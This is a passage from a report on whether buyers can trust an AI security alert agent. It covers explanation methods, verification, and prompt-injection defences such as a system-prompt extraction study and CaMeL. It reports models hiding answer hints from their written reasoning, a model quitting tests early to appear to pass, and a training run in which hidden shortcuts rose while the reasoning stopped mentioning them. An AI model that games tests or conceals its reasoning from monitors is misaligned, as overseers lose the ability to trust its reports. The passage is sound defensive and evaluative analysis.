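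φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S is a group of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the detector's score when it has only the features in S, so the last bracket is the change in score when i is added. The sum covers every possible group, and the fraction weights the groups so that the result is i's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

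Suppose a detector scores a file 0.1 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The features can be added in two orders, A first or B first.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9, a property that the formula guarantees.

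A file "without" its size is hard to define, because every real file has one. SHAP has to replace the missing value with values from other files or with an estimate based on the remaining features. This choice can change how much credit each feature gets for the same file and detector.

LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of an input, records the detector's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only the detector's outputs, so a customer could use them without the vendor's help. Other methods, such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use a neural network's internal values to trace its output back to the input.

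### How feature scores perform on security classifiers

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) tested six explanation methods on four classifiers. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one finds security holes in source code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (which was designed for security) used only the classifiers' outputs. Integrated gradients, LRP and a simpler gradient method used the classifiers' internals.

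| Criterion | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How far the verdict weakens when testers remove the top features | Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall |
| Sparsity | Whether the method picks out few enough features to read | The three methods with internal access did best |
| Completeness | Whether every input gets a usable explanation | The three output-only methods often failed |
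| Stability | Whether repeated runs pick the same features | The output-only methods shared fewer than half their top features between runs |
| Efficiency | Time per explanation | From microseconds to more than 11 minutes |
| Robustness | Whether an attacker can separate the explanation from the verdict | No method was robust |

On one Android detector, repeated runs of the output-only methods shared at most 4% of their top features. On the other, these methods failed to properly explain more than 65% of the apps, most of them harmless. They work by removing features until the verdict changes, but removing parts of a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. This is a serious gap for a buyer worried about missed attacks, because those are attacks the system has judged harmless.

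Even so, the explanations revealed faults that were not apparent from test scores. The PDF detector was 99.4% accurate, but it relied heavily on counting pieces of JavaScript, a programming language that appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker might get past it by disguising the JavaScript or leaving it out. BlackBerry had to fix a similar problem in Cylance's antivirus, which relied too heavily on a few features. The PDF detector also gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has nothing to do with security. By contrast, one Android detector gave weight to an app's permission to send text messages, which makes sense because some malware makes money by secretly texting premium numbers.

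### Explanations that mislead

A dishonest seller can make a classifier look better than it is. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that judged criminal defendants and communities purely by race, and loan applicants purely by gender. LIME and SHAP test a classifier on artificial inputs, which look different from real ones. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to recognise the artificial inputs and send them to a harmless rule, while the discriminatory rule still applied to real people.

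LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every case in two of the datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. SHAP was harder to fool, but the trick still moved race or gender out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless rule used a single feature. The classifiers disguised from SHAP gave the same answer as the originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases, whereas those in the LIME tests always gave the same answer.

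A vendor could use the same trick to hide that its detector ignores every file from a favoured supplier. That would take fraud, which is probably rare, but artificial inputs can mislead analysts even when everyone is honest. In network data, an altered copy may describe a connection whose average packet is larger than its largest packet. The detector will still score it, so the explanation will depend partly on how the detector handles traffic that cannot exist.

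El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much this matters across 12 combinations of network data and classifier. In six of them, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. Once they made its altered copies obey the rules of network traffic, the average overlap in those six fell from a perfect 1 to 0.575. They also changed how LIME chose its copies, so the rules may not account for the whole drop. Still, an analyst who took the original consistency as a sign of reliability would have been wrong. Different methods also disagreed. LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings for the same neural network on one dataset had a correlation of −0.137, so an analyst could infer almost nothing about one ranking from the other.

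Duplicate features can also distort SHAP's credit. Suppose the data in the earlier example also include an exact copy of B that the detector ignores, and SHAP estimates missing features from the ones it has. B and its copy now get about 0.13 each, and A's credit rises from 0.5 to 0.53, though the detector hasn't changed. Mohseni and colleagues, one of whom works at CrowdStrike, saw a similar effect when they added copies of 20 features to a public dataset of Windows programs for malware detection. The original features lost 49.5% of their SHAP credit, while the detector's accuracy stayed the same. Malware data contain many near-duplicate features, because compressing or encrypting a program changes many of its measured properties together.

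Some alternatives to SHAP look better. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) found that a logic-based method gave more stable explanations than SHAP and picked out features SHAP had overlooked that were relevant to known attacks. But stability alone isn't enough, since a method can give the same wrong explanation every time.

### Whether written reasoning matches the cause

The alert agent can explain its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow than a list of scores. It might list which logs it searched, what it found and why it classified the activity as harmless. But a language model generates these notes the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what determined the verdict.

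Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was also longer, on average, when it left out the hint, so a detailed account isn't necessarily a faithful one. An intruder's file name could act as a hint to an AI security agent. The agent might close an alert because the name contains "approved", then write a long explanation about normal network traffic that never mentions the name.

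Another approach is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the worked steps of mathematics problems for 13 models. Arithmetic mistakes cut the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, so their answers clearly depended on the text. Larger models lost much less accuracy. They may have detected the mistakes or reached the answer without relying on the written steps, and an analyst would want to know which.

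Written reasoning can still be very useful for detecting misbehaviour. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes quit its tests early so that it would appear to have passed. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised another model for reasoning about such tricks, it used them less often, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the ones it still used.

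Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how something similar happened by accident at Google. One training run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's work rose by 26% during training, while mentions of them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released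 model, but a buyer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse.

A vendor could easily make this mistake with the alert agent. If customers complain about rambling or worrying notes, the vendor might train the agent to write more reassuring ones, which would reveal fewer of its errors. Buyers should ask whether the vendor, or the developer of the underlying model, has trained the model on its written reasoning.

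OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) offers some reassurance. A model that can't easily control its reasoning on request would probably also struggle to hide something there on purpose. However, Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. Newer models also do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

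### Readings of internal activity

If a model doesn't write down what matters, researchers can look for it in the numbers the model computes. Anthropic's Jacobian lens produces words for the concepts a model represents partway through its work. Suppose the alert agent wrote that it had closed an alert for lack of evidence, but the lens returned "simulation" and "exercise". An investigator would have reason to suspect that the agent had treated a real attack as a drill.

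These readings are very noisy because the lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which corrupt the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the measurements into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it uncovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they describe the work as preliminary.

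Jack Lindsey's update of 3 December describes what Anthropic now expects from such tools. Its interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the company's models by breaking them into parts and tracing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can pay off within about 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in the monitors that watch its models in everyday use, and Lindsey also describes a growing role for them in investigating incidents such as Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision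 for Interpretability*.

A suspicious reading from the tool can justify a closer look, but a clean one doesn't rule out a problem, because the tool may have missed it. Most buyers couldn't obtain either kind of reading, because a vendor that builds on another company's model would have to ask that company to take the readings.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Explanations may make advice look more credible, so people accept more of it, including bad advice.

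Experiments have found that explanations can either increase or reduce people's acceptance of wrong AI answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, participants accepted fewer wrong answers.

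The two results are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on how much effort it takes to check. An analyst can check a claim about a named server in a minute, but a ranking of 30 features or a page of fluent reasoning may take longer to check than the alert would take to investigate. A busy analyst will probably skip the check and still have the impression that somebody has thought the matter through.

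None of these participants were security analysts at work, and there is little evidence about analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that designers often assume showing analysts a model's outputs or explanations is enough, while few studies have measured how different designs affect analysts' decisions. Such studies need to measure more than trust. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment with four styles of explanation that recorded trust, accuracy and how often people changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. Accuracy matters most because people can change a right answer to a wrong one and feel more confident afterwards.

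One remedy is to make analysts think before they see the advice. According to research summarised in *ContextBuddy* (2025), delaying an AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance, but it may also lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice. *ContextBuddy* itself gives analysts evidence for and against each type of attack and doesn't recommend a verdict. Similarly, the AI companion that Banstola and colleagues built gathered evidence from several systems and drafted a report, but left the decision to the analyst.

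This approach suits the alerts the agent passes to people, but not the far larger number of events it closes on its own.

### Finding faults and reviewing incidents

Explanations are most useful for finding faults, because a clue doesn't have to be reliable to be worth following up. If developers suspect from feature scores that their PDF detector depends on JavaScript, they can disguise the JavaScript in some malicious files and see whether the detector still catches them. They may find a weakness before an attacker does, and if the clue is wrong, they have lost only an afternoon.

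An agent's written reasons also help after an incident, provided the company has kept records of what the agent read, which searches it ran, what it did and which version of the model it was using. Investigators can then see where the reasons don't match what the agent did. The records are often better evidence than the reasons. Tsegai and colleagues found that one agent design closed nearly all attack alerts after an empty search, and anyone with the search results and verdicts could have found that pattern by counting.

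Trusting the agent to work alone requires an estimate of how often it is wrong, which explanations don't provide. Even an analyst who read every explanation would not have that estimate, since a wrong verdict can come with a sensible explanation. If one of the cover stories from Canale's tests fooled the agent, for example, it could truthfully report that it closed the alert because of a note about an urgent repair, even though closing the alert was a mistake.

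The 74% in Darktrace's survey who are limiting AI's autonomy until explainability improves may therefore be waiting for the wrong thing. Better explanations would help them understand why the agent isolated a particular computer, but they need to know how often it isolates the wrong one before deciding whether to let it isolate computers without approval.

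## The case for mathematical proof and enforced limits

A company might tolerate an alert agent that sometimes isolates the wrong laptop, but not one that ever isolates the payroll server. Testing can't rule that out, because an attacker can always pick an input that the testers didn't try. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that a 10-kilobyte file has more than 10⁶⁰⁶ variants that differ from it by at most 128 bytes, which is too many for any laboratory to test. A proof can cover them all at once, much as algebra shows that two even numbers always have an even sum without adding every pair.

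A proof's value to a buyer depends on what it proves and what it assumes. Both are very different for a neural network, the ordinary software around it, and a whole AI system acting in the world.

### Proving that a network is robust

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a classifier is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the verdict. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, apply it to malware classifiers. If f is the classifier, x is a file's list of measurements and ε is the largest permitted change to any of them, then f is robust at x when:

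f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

A proof of robustness covers one file and its near neighbours, and it does not show that the classifier's verdict is right. If the classifier labels a piece of malware harmless, the proof shows only that it will label the near neighbours harmless too.

A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network scores a file on two measurements, a and b, and calls it malicious if the score is above zero. Both measurements are 0.5, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.1. One unit computes a − b and another computes b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is 0.3 minus the two outputs. With a and b anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each unit outputs between 0 and 0.2, so the score must lie between −0.1 and 0.3. This range includes scores below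 zero, so it doesn't prove that the network will always call the file malicious.

The range is too wide because it lets both units reach 0.2 at once, which can't happen. The verifier therefore splits the problem in two. If a is at least as large as b, the second unit outputs zero, and if b is larger, the first unit does. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases. These cases cover every permitted change, so none gets the file past the network. Real verifiers use cleverer bounds, but many combine bounding and splitting in this way, a method known as branch and bound. Each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time on a large network. The search may also find a counterexample, a permitted change that does alter the verdict.

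### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did in July 2026 on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Undecided |
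|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | About 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than a model's size. Some properties of the large image classifier let the attacker change only a single pixel, so the verifier has much less to check. The transformers have the same basic design as large language models, and although their developers had cut them down to two or three layers, the winner still ran out of time on 77 of the 200 properties. The language models inside security products have billions of parameters or more, so these results don't show how to verify the alert agent's model.

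The sentence filters are the closest thing to a guardrail in the competition. They classify users' messages, for instance by whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Another model, which the proof doesn't cover, first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for every version, and checked whether the filter classified every point in the box correctly. It failed for 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of those failures may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. Even when the proof succeeds, an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box.

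Verifiers make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but this problem set omits most cases with known counterexamples, so it is poor at exposing false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, which can matter when a score is very close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

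The choice of permitted changes can matter more than the choice of verifier. Robinette and colleagues tested three small malware classifiers, each about 99% accurate, on files described by 2,381 measurements. When every measurement could change by 0.1% of its range, one verifier proved the simplest classifier robust on 19 of 100 files. When only counts and continuous quantities could change, it proved the same classifier robust on 96. The higher figure is more realistic because many of the excluded measurements can't sensibly change by a small amount. For example, a file either has a debug section or doesn't. But 0.1% is still an arbitrary limit, and an attacker who pads a file with ordinary text can change its measured randomness by far more.

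### Proof by majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network's insides. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most common verdict. A small change by an attacker barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't swing many votes. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and a share p of copies get the winning verdict, then no change smaller than R can alter the result:

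R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of the area under the bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The radius measures total change, found by squaring the change to each input value, adding the squares and taking the square root. For an image made of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, it covers a change of just under 0.003 to every value at once, or any change to a single value. In practice p isn't known exactly, so the program estimates a safe lower limit from a sample, and the certificate is very likely, but not certain, to hold.

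Adding 0.07 to a byte of a program makes no sense, so Huang and colleagues delete bytes instead. In their preferred setting, RS-Del deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, classifies 1,000 of these shredded copies and takes the majority verdict. If an attacker alters r bytes, the chance that a copy contains none of them is 0.995ʳ, and the classifier then sees nothing unusual. For 137 bytes:

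0.995¹³⁷ ≈ 0.503

The right verdict still wins even if every copy containing an altered byte gets the wrong one, provided the right verdict won almost every vote beforehand. At 139 altered bytes, the share of copies with no altered bytes drops below one half and the guarantee ends. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when the attacker inserts or removes bytes.

They applied the method to MalConv, the malware classifier from Canale's tests. For 91% of the files in one collection, the verdict was correct and provably no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it. Ordinary accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. On files from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, accuracy fell by nearly seven percentage points, and the guarantee for the typical file covered changes of only up to 22 bytes.

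A limit of 128 bytes is large enough to matter. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of matches by a set of handwritten malware rules depended on fewer bytes than that, so smaller edits could defeat most of those rules. Two published attacks that alter file headers also typically stay within the limit. But other published attacks change tens of kilobytes or several megabytes, while the typical certificate covered about 0.06% of a file. The trick that beat Cylance's antivirus added harmless text to the end of malware, and an attacker can add as much as the detector will accept.

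Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so Huang and colleagues strengthened the certificate for malicious files by requiring fewer votes for a malicious verdict. This raised the typical limit for those files to as much as 582 bytes, still far short of a megabyte, and lowered the limit for harmless files. It had little effect on error rates.

### Limits in the software around the model

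Proof works better for ordinary software, because engineers wrote its rules and can say what it should do. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code follow a mathematical specification, whatever the programs running on it do. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

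The company with the alert agent can use the same idea on a smaller scale. The agent would send each request to isolate a computer to a short gatekeeper program, which would reject the request if the computer is on the protected list. Only the gatekeeper would hold the password that the network's controls accept. An engineer could then prove that no request, whatever it contains, can isolate a computer on the list. The proof would not depend on the AI model's behavior, so it would hold even if an intruder controlled the model's entire output.

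The proof's assumptions can still fail in ordinary ways. A server may have two names, with only one on the list. An employee may edit the list by mistake. The agent may also have a second tool that changes firewall rules, which it could use to cut off the payroll server without "isolating" it. The proof would still be correct, but employees would not be paid.

Enforced limits can also govern the order in which an agent works. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that cannot take disruptive action until it has gone through certain stages of investigation. On recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, its false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other systems. The limits may not account for all of the difference, because the design also includes a second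 agent that challenges each proposed action. At the alert agent's company, 1.8% would still mean about 180 false alarms a day. Requiring a search also doesn't guarantee useful evidence, because the agent may look in the wrong logs.

### A filter that never leaked

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared limits in code with instructions to the model. The researchers hid three secrets, including a password-like token, in a chatbot's instructions. An AI attacker tried to extract them, sending ten messages a round and building on whatever had worked. The study covered nine configurations, including one with no defence, and more than 20,000 attacks. The table shows how long each single defence lasted before a near-complete leak.

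| Defence | Round of near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Filtering the model's replies in code | None in 500 rounds |

The filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the instructions. In repeated runs, alone and combined with the other defences, it let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. (Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 attacks, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.) Without the filter, the combined defence let 23 of 5,000 attacks extract fragments of the instructions, but no secrets.

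The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted a leak only if the reply contained the exact text of a secret or of the instructions, which is also what the filter blocks. An attacker who persuaded the model to encode a token or spell it out letter by letter could have obtained it without the test counting a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The lead researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing and which the paper recommends.

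Someone reading the filter's code could have worked out most of what the 15,000 attacks show. The finding is still valuable, because no clever wording will make the code pass a reply that contains the exact token. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping secrets out of the model's instructions and letting separate software use them, which is better still because a model can't reveal a password it has never received.

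### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that keeps the two apart. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and can extract a date or an address but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a set of rules. For example, it might refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

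This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI assistants, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The loss would probably be larger for the alert agent, because an investigator often can't decide what to look at next until reading the first log.

CaMeL also does not fix the alert agent's central weakness, which is that it has to base its verdict on the log. CaMeL can stop a sentence in the log from making the agent disable a firewall, but an intruder's story about an urgent repair could still convince the second model that an attack was harmless. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their guarantee.

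### Proving a whole AI system safe

David Dalrymple and colleagues go much further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, called a world model, and a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

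For the alert agent, the specification might require that isolating a computer never stop the company from paying its staff. The world model would then have to include every machine that payroll depends on, even an old server that nobody has documented.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world good enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this objection, arguing that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and should err on the side of caution where possible. This works well for a robot arm in a cage, since engineers can assume that the arm might reach any point inside, but less well in security, where intruders look for whatever the model left out. A very cautious model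 would assume that any computer might be compromised and any log might be false. Under those assumptions, an agent might be provably harmless only if it never isolated anything.

### Cheaper proofs

The labor required used to be reason enough to ignore most of these ideas. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each line of code. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that language models would remove this obstacle. They can write proofs that a small, trusted program checks step by step. If a model makes something up, the checker will reject the faulty proof. By late 2026, AI agents were writing long machine-checked proofs in days or weeks.

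AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no wrong answers recorded in the main track. A vendor could now reasonably be expected to prove that a short gatekeeper program does what its specification says.

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the main source of error. An AI could prove that the agent never isolates a computer called PAYROLL-01, and the proof would still pass every check after somebody renamed the server, even though it no longer covered that server. For this reason, Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that people should keep authority over the specification even when machines do the building and checking. Somebody who knows the company still has to read the specification and judge whether it states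 what the company needs.

### No formula for "malicious"

The main objection to relying on proof is that a buyer wants the agent to recognise malicious activity, and nobody can define "malicious" precisely. For example, an intruder may use the same remote-control program as the IT department. Only the permission differs, so no property of the file could distinguish the two uses.

Even a precise definition wouldn't be enough. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus that spreads copies of itself. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless, so either answer would be wrong.

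The objection rules out a proof that the alert agent catches 95% of real attacks. It also limits the value of a robustness certificate. A certificate can show that no change of 128 bytes alters the verdict, but this doesn't establish that no attacker can disguise the file, because attackers can change more than 128 bytes. Failed proofs are often more useful here than successful ones, since a counterexample can show developers a weakness to repair.

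The objection has much less force against claims about what the agent has authority to do. The rule "Never isolate these 40 servers" is close to what the company wants, although its real goal is to stay in business, and a server not on the list may turn out to matter too. The rule also prevents the agent from using its fastest response against an intruder who reaches one of the 40, so the company needs someone on call who can isolate those machines by hand.

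Some limits reduce the harm from mistakes without anyone having to define a mistake. If the gatekeeper allows five isolations an hour, no error or deception can make the agent cut off more than 120 computers in a day. The cap would also slow the agent's response if ransomware reached 50 computers in ten minutes, so the company might let an analyst lift it.

Wrongly closed alerts are harder to contain. The company could forbid the agent from closing any event involving the 40 servers, and the gatekeeper could enforce that without judging whether the event was an attack. But if those servers account for 2% of the day's events, analysts would have 200 more events to judge each day. At 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours of work.

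## The case for trusting only a record in use

Software limits can stop the alert agent from isolating the payroll server, but they can't make its verdicts correct. The most sceptical buyers want to find out how often the verdicts are correct by watching the agent work on their own network, and to extend its authority only as evidence builds up. Their argument assumes only that the gap between an agent's performance in tests and in use is often large and hard to predict, not that tests are worthless.

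### Ten mistakes in testing

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, looking for ten common mistakes, or pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table shows how each pitfall could spoil a test of the alert agent.

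| Pitfall | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The test events come from a network unlike the company's |
| Inaccurate labels | The answer key lists some real attacks as harmless |
| Data snooping | The agent learns from information it would not have in use, such as later attacks |
| Spurious correlations | All the test attacks come from one range of addresses, and the agent learns the addresses |
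| Biased parameter selection | Developers pick the alarm threshold that scores best on the test itself |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody checks whether a simple rule would do as well |
| Inappropriate measures | The results give accuracy but not the miss rate |
| Base-rate fallacy | Readers forget how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the agent on a working network |
| Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers an attacker who targets the agent |

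Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, data snooping affected 73%, and more than half relied on laboratory tests without properly discussing the practical limits. The papers acknowledged only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 49 replied, and all agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall.

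An experiment with Android apps shows how much such a mistake can matter. Arp and colleagues trained and tested two published methods of detecting malicious apps, always taking the harmless apps from Google's store. DREBIN missed 3.6% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese stores and 15.4% when they came from Google's store too. The other method's miss rate rose from 11.7% to 26.6%. DREBIN's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who looked at accuracy would hardly have noticed. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, which suggests that the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

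Later research doesn't seem much more careful. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined security papers that use or study large language models, and found that their authors discussed only 15.71% of the likely pitfalls. Its list of pitfalls differs from the earlier one, so the lower figure doesn't prove that practice has got worse. None of the papers discussed "model ambiguity", the failure to identify exactly which model a study used. This matters to buyers because changing the model can turn a poor detector into a good one, as Yang and colleagues found with AI-Infra-Guard. These papers had also gone through expert review, which a vendor's own tests usually haven't.

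### Safe code that looks dangerous

In September 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released the Deception Benchmark, which measures how well AI models tell real security holes from false ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, reports that AWS scores models on 9,695 code samples. About half contain a real hole. The rest appear to, but something in the code or its surroundings makes the hole impossible to exploit.

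AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives results for 12 models, four of which are shown in the table. AWS first asked each model for a verdict and then tried a stricter request, which it calls proof-of-exploit prompting.

| Model | Safe code flagged, plain request | Holes missed, plain request | Safe code flagged, strict request | Holes missed, strict request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
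| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

Mistral Large missed nothing on the plain request because it flagged almost everything. The strict request reduced false alarms for every model but caused more misses. AWS thinks a system fit for everyday use should keep its rates of false alarms and misses both below 10%, and none of the 12 models did so with either request.

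The models did worst on 2,707 samples in which the danger depended on where the code ran. If a network rule blocked the only route an attacker could use, for example, the models tended to flag the code anyway and ignore the rule beside it. The alert agent has the same difficulty with a remote log-in at 3 a.m., which may be an intruder at one company and a night-shift employee at another.

These error rates are much higher than a buyer should expect on ordinary code, because AWS threw out samples that models found easy. AWS also gave each model a single pass without tools and did not test the newest models of late 2026. It doubts that extra steps would help much, since a working attack proves code unsafe but nothing comparable proves it safe. Tsegai and colleagues give some reason to disagree, though on the different task of judging alerts, where they greatly reduced misses by rearranging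 the agents around the same model.

Even an accurate benchmark score has to be combined with facts about the company to predict how a tool will perform there. Suppose the alert agent wrongly flagged 41.5% of harmless events that look like attacks and no other harmless events. It would raise about 41 false alarms a day if 1% of the company's harmless events look like attacks, and about 207 if 5% do. Finding out which percentage is closer to the truth requires examining the company's own events.

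### Models that misjudge whether a situation is real

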